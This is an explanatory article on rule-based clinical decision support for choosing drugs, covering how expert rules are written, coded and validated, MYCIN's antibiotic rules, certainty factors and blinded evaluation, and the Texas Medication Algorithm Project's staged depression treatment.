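# Rule-based decision support for choosing drugs: how expert rules are built, tested, and relied on

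## What a drug-selection rule is and how it reaches the clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) describes these tools as bringing together patient information, clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care. Checking drugs is one of the oldest uses. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks, 2019) traces medication systems to the 1960s, when they helped pharmacists look for allergies, wrong doses, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions.

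Much of this software uses drug-selection rules. Each rule is a statement, in a form a computer can apply, that a patient feature counts for or against a particular drug. The rules are stored in a knowledge base, separate from the program that applies them, so a pharmacist can correct a rule without anyone rewriting the program.

### The parts of one rule

Venlafaxine, an antidepressant, can raise blood pressure, so hypertension (high blood pressure) is a reason against choosing it. When written as a rule, this judgement has six parts.

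| Part | In this rule |
|---|---|
| Patient feature | Hypertension |
| Drug | Venlafaxine |
| Direction | Against |
| Strength | Less preferred, but not forbidden |
| Reason | The drug can raise blood pressure, more so at high doses |
| Source | The blood pressure warning in the US drug label |

A rule-writer can easily misjudge how strongly a rule should discourage a drug. In its US label for extended-release venlafaxine (*EFFEXOR XR*, revised August 2022), Pfizer tells doctors to control existing hypertension before starting the drug and to use caution afterwards. The only contraindications, or circumstances that rule the drug out, are allergy to venlafaxine and use with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants. A rule that coded hypertension as "never" would therefore be stricter than the label. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations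 influence clinician treatment selections*, stayed closer to the label by treating venlafaxine as "less-preferred" for a fictional patient with hypertensive heart disease.

The patient feature also has to be defined more precisely than it might seem. *Antidepressants table* (Teboul, 2022), a chart for choosing among antidepressants, has an entry for "heart disease or uncontrolled hypertension", next to entries for patients who want to quit smoking or often forget their pills. A psychiatrist reading the chart can decide whether a patient's blood pressure is under control, but a computer needs a diagnosis code or a number to do so.

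The dose also matters. Primary Care Notebook's *Venlafaxine and hypertension* cites a meta-analysis of 3,744 trial patients. Hypertension occurred in 1.7% of those on 100 mg a day or less, in 3.5% to 3.7% of those on 101 to 300 mg, and in 9.1% of those on more than 300 mg, against 2.2% on placebo. The highest dose group exceeded the US label's maximum for depression, which is 225 mg. A rule without a dose condition treats a patient on 75 mg, where the trials found no excess over placebo, the same as a patient on 350 mg. The figures also describe depressed patients in general. Applying them to someone who already has hypertension is a reasonable expert inference, but the percentages do not measure the risk for such patients.

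### From the patient's record to the screen

Suppose a doctor opens the record of a patient with depression and selects venlafaxine. *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from HL7, which sets formats for health data, defines how the record system can call a decision support service at that moment. MITRE's *CDS Hooks Intro* describes the sequence. Selecting an order is a "hook", an event that triggers the call. The service requests the relevant patient data, here diagnoses, blood pressure readings and current drugs. It checks the data against the conditions of its rules, finds that the hypertension rule applies, and returns a "card", a short message that the record system displays.

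Hospitals can also connect rules to their ordering software themselves. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a system in which pharmacists used medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013 to write rules for 150 widely used and error-prone drugs. Each time a physician submits an order, the ordering software calls the rule program, which returns any warnings to the physician, who then cancels the order or goes ahead.

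The same rule can produce a recommendation or an alert. A recommendation is advice on which drug to use, given before the clinician chooses. For example, the hypertension rule would move venlafaxine down the list of candidates. An alert is a warning shown after the clinician enters an order, and going ahead despite it is called an override. Some alerts are hard stops, which the clinician cannot simply dismiss.

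Rules can conflict when several apply at once. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks give the example of nortriptyline, another antidepressant, ordered for a patient who has failing kidneys and liver and who also breaks the drug down slowly for genetic reasons. Software that handles each feature separately issues three alerts, each with different dosing advice, and the doctor has to work out which to follow.

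Missing data cause a less noticeable problem, because a rule about hypertension does nothing if nobody recorded the hypertension. *A Personalized Ontology-Based Decision Support System for Complex Chronic Patients* (Román-Villarán, Alvarez-Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built in Seville for patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The system shows the doctor which rules could not run because information was missing, and what they would have advised if the missing value had met the condition. For each recommendation, the doctor can also see the facts that triggered it and the guideline page it is based on.

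Research on decision support uses several terms for human error. Automation bias is relying on a computer's output instead of checking the facts oneself. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026, notes the agency's concern that this bias is worse when time is short. An omission error is missing a problem because the software gave no warning, and a commission error is following advice or an alert that is wrong. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many unimportant ones. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* notes that tired clinicians dismiss relevant alerts as well as irrelevant ones.

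### How experts write the rules

Rule writers usually start from guidelines and drug labels. Labels seem convenient because they are meant to guide prescribers. Overby, Tarczy-Hornoch and colleagues (2010) tested how well labels could serve as a source of rules in *Feasibility of incorporating genomic knowledge into electronic medical records*. They took the US labels of 28 drugs that the FDA had linked to genetic or similar markers, found 79 passages that could guide a decision, and rewrote 77 of them by hand as 106 if-then rules. For example, one rule was that if a patient has a gene variant that slows the breakdown of the painkiller celecoxib, then the dose should be halved.

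They next sorted the rules by the label's wording. Rules with "may" or "could" were information only (39%), rules with a clear action and "should" or "will" were recommendations (39%), and rules that stated any harm were warnings (22%). The sorting left room for judgement. For example, a rule that the dose of atomoxetine, a drug for attention deficit disorder, "should be adjusted" was classed as information, presumably because it gives no amount. One author classified all the rules, and the others reviewed the results informally.

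The larger obstacle was the data in the patient record. Only 32% of the 106 rules could run on data that the University of Washington's system already held in coded form. Adding supporting definitions, such as which gene variants make someone a poor metaboliser, raised that to 50%. The team estimated that feasible additions to the system, the largest being new fields for microbiology results, would raise it to 89%.

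Experts decide what the sources leave unsettled, and in psychiatry they have to do so early. *Personalized Antidepressant Selection and Pathway to Novel Treatments* points out that guidelines advise choosing an antidepressant by features such as side effects and patient preference, without clinical evidence that these can guide the choice. The psychopharmacologists who wrote rules for Jacobs and colleagues favoured sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The reasoning is pharmacological, since the drug causes drowsiness and the patient cannot sleep, and it does not require a trial showing that these patients recover sooner. Panels sometimes settle such points by the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds, with feedback between rounds, until they agree or clearly will not.

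The next step is to code the rules. Román-Villarán and colleagues gave each rule a clinical concept, a premise (true or false, above or below a number) and a statement to display. Their simplest rules depend on one fact. For example, if the patient takes ticlopidine, an anti-clotting drug, the system advises stopping it. Other rules combine several facts. If the patient has atrial fibrillation and either a narrowed mitral valve or a mechanical heart valve, the system advises against four newer anticoagulants. Two informatics researchers extracted the rules, in part by searching long documents for keywords, and three clinicians checked them. This produced 59 recommendations. Only 52% of the concepts had a match in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, which makes the rules harder to move to another hospital.

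Coding also adds errors, because someone must list every code that counts as "hypertension" or as a given route for taking a drug. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases in which route coding caused false alerts or suppressed necessary ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body.

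*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hospital pharmacy team in Lille, France, developed and reviewed its rules in two stages. Pharmacists first proposed each rule and worked it up with a project team of three clinical pharmacists. The whole clinical pharmacy team and a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and laboratory specialists then reviewed the rule and set its triggering criteria, a severity score, the change to suggest to the physician and the steps for the pharmacist to take. Alerts with a score of 7 or more went to an on-call pharmacist. One rule covered patients still taking a vitamin K antagonist, a blood thinner, when a clotting test showed that its effect was dangerously strong.

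The Lille software had no access to vital signs, so a venlafaxine rule there would have had to infer hypertension from other data, such as a prescription for a blood pressure drug.

After review, the team tests the rule, publishes it and keeps it up to date. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* treats all these steps, and reporting on rules in use, as parts of one authoring process. Maintenance is ongoing. The Lille collection grew from 34 rules in July 2019 to 89 in April 2021, and the pharmacists revised rules in response to user complaints and new data. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists what can break a working rule: new clinical advice, a changed workflow, a software release or a new hospital policy. CIRCLE's *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises 47 protective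 practices, though it notes that many organisations lack the staff and money for all of them.

### Expert rules and models fitted to patient data

Experts start from a reason when they write a rule, whereas a fitted model is built from the records of past patients. A statistical procedure looks for patterns in those records that link patient features to outcomes, then uses them to rank drugs for the next patient. The patterns may not match any reason a clinician would recognise, and Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks attribute the slow adoption of such "black box" systems in practice to distrust.

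Fitting a model to data does not guarantee a better choice either. *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* scored models on whether their three top-ranked antidepressants led to stable treatment. A model that used patients' demographic details and diagnosis codes had an accuracy of 0.622, compared with 0.602 for a fixed list of three commonly stable drugs given for every patient. The comparison is rough because the researchers could score only 47% of patients for the model and 64% for the fixed list.

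A clinician can read an expert rule and object to it, but even if many patients have bad outcomes, the rule stays the same until somebody edits it.

### Four questions for validation

Developers use "validated" to mean very different things. Román-Villarán and colleagues called their system validated after running it on one real patient's past data, and they said that testing in a real clinical setting was still to come. It helps to ask four separate questions, and the Lille figures show how much the answers can differ.

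Developers can check whether the code does what its author meant by testing it on invented patients for whom they know the right output, or by auditing live alerts. Over 22 months the Lille system issued 4,564 alerts, of which 3,612 (79%) met the rule's criteria exactly. Many of the rest came from late or missing data, for example when a physician had already stopped the drug. An audit of live alerts cannot count those that should have appeared but did not.

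To test whether experts agree with a system's output, researchers often use vignettes, which are short written patient cases, and measure expert concordance, the agreement between a choice and those of an expert panel. Jacobs and colleagues had five psychopharmacologists rate 24 antidepressant options for each vignette. When experts also wrote the rules, a high score may show only that experts agree with one another. For alerts, the usual measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Pharmacists in Lille judged about 30% of the technically valid alerts worth raising with a physician. When they did not raise an alert, they most often blamed the software's poor performance, though sometimes they preferred to monitor the patient for a while.

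Physicians in Lille accepted about 65% of the pharmacists' suggestions, so the alerts led to changed prescriptions. However, Robert and colleagues did not compare the results with the same wards working without the system, and the pharmacists might have caught some of those problems in their ordinary reviews. Determining whether clinicians choose drugs better with the software requires comparing similar decisions made with and without it.

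Showing that a rule helps patients requires evidence on symptoms, side effects, hospital admissions or deaths, preferably from a randomised trial. The Lille study measured none of these. Even if the code for the venlafaxine rule ran correctly, experts endorsed the rule and doctors followed it, patients could still be worse off. Doctors might avoid the antidepressant that would have worked because of a possible rise in blood pressure that they could have monitored and treated.

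## How MYCIN chose antibiotics from expert rules

MYCIN was a computer program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe for severe infections. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and then for meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). In the first day or two, laboratory tests often cannot identify the organism responsible, and the patient cannot wait, so the doctor has to choose drugs that cover the likely causes. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the team's papers on how it wrote and tested the rules and why the program never entered routine clinical use.

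### Getting rules out of experts

Two medical experts who worked with the team, Cohen and Axline, supplied the early rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of that book, asking them for everything they knew was useless because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The programmers instead discussed difficult patients with them and pressed them to justify each question and decision. Each justification gave the programmers a small fact that could stand alone as a rule. The programmers had first tried to store the knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but found it hard to fit even a page or two of a textbook into such a network. The experts could also read and criticise separate rules.

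By 1973, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the team had run about a hundred bacteraemia cases through the program, changing the rules whenever a problem appeared. The program kept the doctor's answers for each case, so the team could rerun old cases after adding a rule to see whether it had made previously good advice worse. The number of rules grew from 200 in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978.

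RULE040 shows how an expert's remark became code. The expert would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium, only when already suspecting it, and finding the lesions would strengthen the suspicion. Shortliffe (1976) gives the resulting rule in *Details of the Consultation System*. If the culture came from blood, the organism may be *Pseudomonas*, and the patient has the lesions, called ecthyma gangrenosum, the program concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

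The rule leaves out why the lesions point to that organism. Another MYCIN rule advises against tetracycline in young children but omits the reason, which is that their bones and teeth are still developing. These omissions did not affect the program's advice, but they made the rules poor teaching material. When the team tried to teach students with them, it found that scattered conclusions without causes were hard to remember.

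### Working backwards from the treatment

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means starting from the question to be settled and working back to the facts needed to settle it. Every consultation began with one goal rule, RULE092. In outline, if some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, then it should list the possible drugs and pick the best. Shortliffe traces how the program tests the first condition:

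1. The goal rule needs to know whether any organism requires treatment.
2. RULE090 can answer that, because it concludes that an organism associated with significant disease requires treatment. The program has no organisms on file yet, so it asks the doctor whether there are any.
3. For each organism, RULE090 needs to know whether it is significant or, for example, a contaminant. Five other rules bear on this.
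4. One of them, RULE038, treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
5. No rule can work out where a culture came from, so the program asks the doctor.

The program then passes the answer back up the chain of rules. If the answer makes one of a rule's conditions false, the program drops that rule without checking its remaining conditions, which spares the doctor some questions. Because most rules give only partial evidence, the program tries every relevant rule, even after one succeeds.

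The program asks the doctor for laboratory facts, such as the identity of an organism, before trying to deduce them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries its rules first and asks only if they fail. If the doctor answers "unknown", the program ignores any rule it cannot evaluate and uses the others.

RULE040 draws a conclusion about the organism's identity, but one of its conditions also concerns that identity, so plain backward chaining would loop. MYCIN therefore tries such rules only after all the other rules about the organism's identity.

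Each of MYCIN's questions came from a particular rule, so the program could explain why it was asking. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule that needed the answer, and typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion.

### The arithmetic of certainty factors

Cohen and Axline rarely spoke in certainties when describing what a finding meant. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they used words such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". The team represented this hedging with certainty factors, which are numbers from −1 (the conclusion is false) to +1 (it is true). A factor of 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. The expert sets a factor for each rule, and each fact about the patient has one too. The program uses +1 for a doctor's answer unless the doctor enters a lower number.

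MYCIN calculates a rule's contribution by multiplying the rule's own factor by the lowest factor among its conditions. A condition at 0.2 or below counts as false. For example, one rule has a factor of 0.7 for *Streptococcus* if the organism stains gram-positive (a standard laboratory test), is round, and grows in chains. If the doctor is certain of the first two findings but gives the chains a factor of 0.8, the rule contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

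Now suppose that a second rule also supports *Streptococcus* and contributes 0.50. Two supporting contributions X and Y combine as

X + Y(1 − X)

which gives 0.56 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.44 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

The result does not mean that the patient has a 78% chance of a streptococcal infection. A factor measures how much a finding should *increase* belief in a conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, gives the nearest equivalent in probabilities:

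(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the probability after it. If evidence raises the chance of an infection from 50% to 80%, the formula gives 0.6. The factor and the final probability are nearly the same only when the starting probability is very small.

The experts' certainty factors also reflected how much harm a mistake could do. *Pseudomonas* is one of several organisms that can infect a burned patient, but it often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight to make sure treatment would cover it. The team eventually concluded that the factors were better understood as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. Otherwise, experts would have had to estimate likelihood and harm separately, and more precisely than they could or would.

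The formula also treats each rule as separate evidence, even when two rules rest on related findings, such as a fever and a high white cell count. Rule writers had to correct for this by putting related findings into one rule or lowering the factors. Many weak rules can also push a total close to 1. In the original version, contrary evidence then had too much effect. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold for taking it seriously. From about 1977 a revised formula gave 0.99 in the same case. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, analysed the assumptions needed to interpret the method's numbers in terms of probability. A later review, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, favoured belief networks, a similar representation that follows probability theory.

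Team members also argued about how to set the factors. In emails from 1976, they discussed Victor Yu's meningitis rules, which used values as fine as 0.05 and 0.10. William Clancey objected that nobody had a clear sense of the difference between the two, although small changes in that range could decide whether later rules ran. Jan Aikins doubted that specialists on the East Coast would accept Stanford's numbers.

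In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of the rules' certainty factors mattered by rounding them to coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When the only positive values were one third, two thirds and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only one. When the only positive values were 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The treatment could stay the same when the diagnosis changed because one antibiotic often covers many organisms. The result supports the team's view that, at least for infections, the content of the rules mattered more than their exact numbers. The same rounding could change the treatment more often in a field where each diagnosis calls for its own drug.

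### From suspected organisms to a prescription

Once MYCIN had certainty factors for each organism, it listed the identities likely enough to need treatment and looked up a rule naming suitable drugs for each one. The rule for *Pseudomonas* gave 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, 0.65 for carbenicillin and 0.64 for sulfisoxazole. Unlike certainty factors, these numbers were probabilities that a local sample would be sensitive to the drug, and they came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory. If the laboratory had tested the patient's own organism, MYCIN used that result instead of the general figure.

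The first version of MYCIN treated drug sensitivities within 0.05 of each other as equal and ranked those drugs by the experts' ratings of effectiveness, on a scale from 1 to 10. This put gentamicin first for *Pseudomonas*. The program tended to keep a drug the patient was already taking if it might work, and it looked for one drug that could cover several organisms. Finally, it checked the chosen drugs against rules on age, allergies and other contraindications, and ranked the candidates again if a drug failed this check.

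The contraindications were written as rules, but ordinary LISP code ranked the drugs and searched for overlaps. MYCIN generated explanations by retrieving rules, so it could show why *Pseudomonas* was a suspected cause but could not properly show why it recommended gentamicin. As the programmers patched the code for special cases, they also lost track of how each change would affect the advice.

*Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* (Clancey, 1977) describes the replacement for MYCIN's earlier method of choosing drugs. The main difficulty is that giving the best drug for each of four organisms might require four drugs, while a patient should usually get no more than two because of side effects, interactions and cost. Clancey separated the choice of the best drug for each organism from the need to limit the number of drugs.

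First, rules sort the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices. The program then proposes combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first and a second choice, then a first and a third, and so on. It recommends the first combination that covers all the most likely organisms, contains no two drugs of the same class, and includes no drug contraindicated for the patient. It checks for contraindications last because that test takes the most computing.

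The program recorded each decision so that it could explain its choices to the doctor. When asked why it recommended chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, it listed its reasons: the drug was a treatment of choice for that organism in meningitis, the organism was sensitive to it, the patient had no contraindications, and the drug was part of the combination that covered all the likely organisms with the fewest drugs. Doctors could also enter their own prescription for comparison. In one example, the doctor proposed ampicillin with gentamicin. The program found no contraindication but ranked the proposal below its own combination of chloramphenicol and gentamicin, because gentamicin alone was only a third choice against *Klebsiella*, one of the likely organisms.

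Clancey writes that the medical experts had given the team an unstructured list of considerations and "were not sure how conflicting constraints should be resolved". They knew that a good prescription uses effective drugs and few of them, but the design of the program determined the order of priorities, including how much effectiveness to give up for one fewer drug.

### The blinded evaluation

In each of the team's first two evaluations, specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteraemia and approved about 75% of it. The team was disappointed because it had wanted 90% approval before letting doctors use the program, but it did not know what score a human specialist would get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were really about whether computers belonged in medicine.

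*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems by hiding MYCIN's prescriptions among those written by people. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case that ended before treatment began, and gave MYCIN only the facts in that summary.

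The same summaries went to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow training in the field, a resident and a medical student. None had worked on MYCIN, and all could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the hospital had given, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, first wrote down their own choice for each patient. They then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the raters did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

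| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
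| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, compared with a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. The ten prescribers' scores differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01), but that test covers the whole group, including the student, so it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best faculty member, who was only two ratings behind. The results suggest that the program prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists.

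The last column instead shows whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN never failed on this count, and neither did three of the faculty or the hospital's own doctors. However, to be safe, the hospital's doctors had given two or three broad-spectrum drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN's prescriptions did not get approval from a majority of the raters in three cases. In all three, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many raters wanted two drugs. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four raters also chose penicillin alone, and the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. A program designed to use few drugs would be expected to receive lower ratings in such cases.

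### What the raters' disagreement does to the result

The outside specialists often disagreed with one another. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same data by Reed Letsinger, who found that for 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight raters agreed. On average, any two raters gave the same verdict 59.1% of the time. Two people accepting prescriptions at random at the raters' overall rate, 428 of 800 judgments, would have agreed about 50% of the time.

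This much disagreement among the raters pulls all the scores towards the middle. If they had split evenly on every prescription, each prescriber would have scored 40 out of 80, however good or bad. The small gap between MYCIN and the faculty may therefore hide a real difference in either direction. A score of 65% is also much better than it sounds, because the raters would have objected to many of a specialist's prescriptions even if all of them were sensible.

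Letsinger calculated how the outside experts would have rated one another's prescriptions, wherever those matched one already in the study. The experts averaged 69.9%, higher than MYCIN, and half of them scored higher than the study's top prescriber.

Some ratings were inconsistent. In 15 instances, a rater rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22, a rater judged the same treatment differently when it came from different prescribers. This was probably because the forms showed doses, which raters were supposed to ignore when judging the choice of drug. These 37 ratings were under 5% of the total, but MYCIN led the faculty average by fewer than eight ratings.

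Ten cases are also very few. Each contributes eight ratings, or 10 percentage points of a prescriber's score, so one different patient could have erased MYCIN's lead over the faculty average. A single case of tuberculous meningitis accounted for five of the seven times someone missed a treatable organism. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number and explained that the raters could not reasonably have judged many more. They deliberately chose hard and varied cases, which made the test more demanding, but the results are little evidence of performance on ordinary patients.

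The study's main strength is that the raters had not written the rules. Later researchers have often used expert panels as the standard of correctness, as Jacobs and colleagues did for antidepressants, but their raters were not always blind to the source of the advice. The method measures agreement with experts, not benefit to patients. The MYCIN team openly accepted this limit and counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They chose this standard because patients with severe infections sometimes die despite the best treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong one.

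### Why hospitals never used it

The team never tested MYCIN on hospital wards, as it had intended, and stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978, before the meningitis results were published. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team attributes this to several causes other than the quality of MYCIN's advice.

MYCIN took too long to use. A consultation usually involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose as the team added rules. Doctors could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program asked for it. They also had to type in results that were already stored on other computers in the same building. The team thought about connecting the machines but could not justify the expense for a research program. It concluded that most doctors would rather telephone a specialist than use MYCIN.

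MYCIN also needed computers that hospitals did not have. The team wrote it in Interlisp, a version of LISP that ran on the large machines in computer science laboratories, and nobody on the team wanted to rewrite it for smaller ones. Even on suitable computers, MYCIN would not have been worth its cost because it covered only bacteraemia and meningitis.

The project also ran short of money and people. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, but the team believed it still had research to do. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the team found funding only for the computer science work, and by 1977 the medical collaborators were moving on. The doctors closest to the project worked in a teaching hospital, where they may have needed less help with antibiotics than doctors elsewhere, or at least did not want it.

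The team later said it had been naive to assume that a program which solved an important problem well would spread by itself. For its next system, a cancer treatment program called ONCOCIN, it experimented with having the doctor enter a treatment plan first. The program interrupted only if it rated that plan significantly worse than its own.

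## The Texas Medication Algorithm Project and its computer version

MYCIN advised on one urgent choice, but treating depression takes a series of choices, because many patients do not improve on the first drug and it takes weeks to find out. The Texas Medication Algorithm Project (TMAP) was set up to write rules for such a series. The Texas Department of Mental Health and Mental Retardation, which ran the state's public psychiatric services, began the project in late 1995 with researchers from Texas universities. They produced medication algorithms for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder. Each algorithm is a written sequence of treatments, with instructions on how long to try each one and what to do if it fails. Programmers later turned the depression algorithm into software called CompTMAP.

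Rush, Crismon and colleagues (2003) explain why the department wanted this in *Texas Medication Algorithm Project, Phase 3 (TMAP-3)*. Doctors and clinics varied widely in how they medicated people with severe mental illness, and some patients got the wrong drug, too low a dose or too short a trial. The project assumed that patients with the same disorder are alike enough for one sequence of medications to suit most of them.

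### How the panel agreed on a sequence

The depression panel met in Galveston. In *The Texas Medication Algorithm Project*, Crismon, Trivedi and colleagues (1999) describe the panel's members as academic psychiatrists and drug specialists from around the country, doctors from the state's clinics, administrators, patients and relatives. The members read a federal guideline and selected papers in advance, listened to presentations, and then argued face to face until they had a draft. They did not use the Delphi method.

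The panel graded its evidence as level A (randomised controlled trials), level B (open trials and retrospective analyses), or level C (case reports and expert opinion). It usually preferred higher-level evidence, but could choose weaker evidence that answered the question better. If members could not agree, or knew too little, they left the treatment out, so a missing treatment was not necessarily a bad one.

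The panel argued longest over patients whose first drug had not worked well enough, and it allowed two options. Switching to another drug keeps treatment simple and, according to level B evidence, helps about half of patients. Adding a second drug (augmentation) avoids giving up a partial improvement.

It also refused to limit the sequence to a short list of cheaper drugs, arguing that medication made up only 2% to 4% of spending on mental health care. The first version had five stages, starting with newer antidepressants, preferably a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) such as fluoxetine. Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) first appeared at the fourth stage.

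### The 2008 depression manual

By 2008 the sequence had eight numbered stages. The table summarises the version for depression without psychosis in the *Texas Medication Algorithm Project Procedural Manual* (Suehs, Argo and colleagues, 2008).

| Stage | Treatments allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment and discussion of options, including psychotherapy |
| 1 | One antidepressant: an SSRI, an SNRI (venlafaxine or duloxetine), bupropion or mirtazapine |
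| 1A | For partial response: keep the first drug and add one that works differently |
| 2 | One antidepressant from the same list, but of a different class |
| 2A | For partial response: add a drug, as in 1A |
| 3 | Two drugs together, such as an SSRI with bupropion; or a tricyclic (an older antidepressant), with or without lithium; or a monoamine oxidase inhibitor |
| 3A | For partial response: add lamotrigine, bupropion, mirtazapine or a dopamine-like drug |
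| 4 | Whichever Stage 3 approach the patient has not had, or ECT |
| 5 | ECT or vagus nerve stimulation (an implanted device), with an antidepressant |
| 6 | Three drugs together |
| 7 and 8 | Other combinations of two or three drugs; ECT or nerve stimulation if not yet used |

Depression with psychosis has its own six-stage sequence, which starts with an antidepressant plus an antipsychotic, or with ECT.

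Suehs and colleagues make clear that much of the order is judgement. Stages 6 to 8 rest on expert opinion because there was very little evidence about patients for whom so many treatments had failed. The algorithm holds back tricyclics and monoamine oxidase inhibitors until Stage 3, despite level A evidence that they work, because they are harder to tolerate and less safe. At Stage 2, the panel chose a switch to a different class of drug, even though trials had found about the same remission rate when patients switched from one SSRI to another. It did not want patients to reach drug combinations without having tried different mechanisms.

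The timing depends on a questionnaire, the 16-item Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS). Each item scores 0 to 3. Four items concern sleep, four concern appetite and weight, and two concern restlessness or slowing, but only the highest score in each of these groups counts. The other six items count individually, so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 5 or less is remission, 6 to 8 is partial response, and 9 or more is nonresponse. The manual recommends visits at weeks 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12. It calls these visits and the start of treatment critical decision points.

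An invented patient has a starting score of 17, no psychosis and no earlier treatment. She and her doctor choose sertraline, an SSRI, and she tolerates each drug well.

| Visit | Score | What the manual offers | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, week 0 | 17 | Start at the low end of the dose range | Starts sertraline |
| Week 2 | 15 | Raise the dose gradually | Raises it |
| Week 4 | 13 | Raise the dose or switch | Raises it |
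| Week 6 | 11 | Add a drug or switch | Switches to bupropion |
| Stage 2, week 2 | 10 | Raise the dose gradually | Raises it |
| Week 4 | 8 | Continue; consider a higher dose | Continues |
| Week 6 | 7 | Raise the dose or add a drug | Raises it |
| Week 9 | 5 | Continue the dose | Continues |
| Week 12 | 4 | Move to follow-up | Continues bupropion for at least 6 to 9 months |

The schedule restarts when she changes drugs, so she takes 18 weeks to reach follow-up. If the side effects had been intolerable, the table would have allowed a switch as early as week 2.

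The cut-offs are based on a patient's current score, regardless of how much it has improved. At week 6 of Stage 1 her score had fallen by 35% to 11, which still counts as nonresponse. The 1999 panel had used the doctor's overall impression of improvement, and classed a change of 25% to 49% as partial response. In the 2008 flowchart, partial responders go to Stage 1A and nonresponders go to Stage 2, but the table of decision points also lets the doctor add a drug for a nonresponder at week 6.

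The manual's text also lists lithium among the drugs to add at Stage 1A, but the flowchart omits it. A programmer has to resolve such differences, even though a doctor can easily tolerate them.

### What the doctor still decides

The manual sets the order of treatments, the measurement, and when doctor and patient should reconsider treatment. It usually does not pick the drug. Stage 1 alone lists nine drugs, which the panel considered about equally effective for patients who had not been treated before. The doctor chooses among them based on the patient's other illnesses, current medication and preference, and any past response to these drugs by the patient or family members. Doctors may also start a patient at a later stage, skip stages or depart from the sequence, provided they record why.

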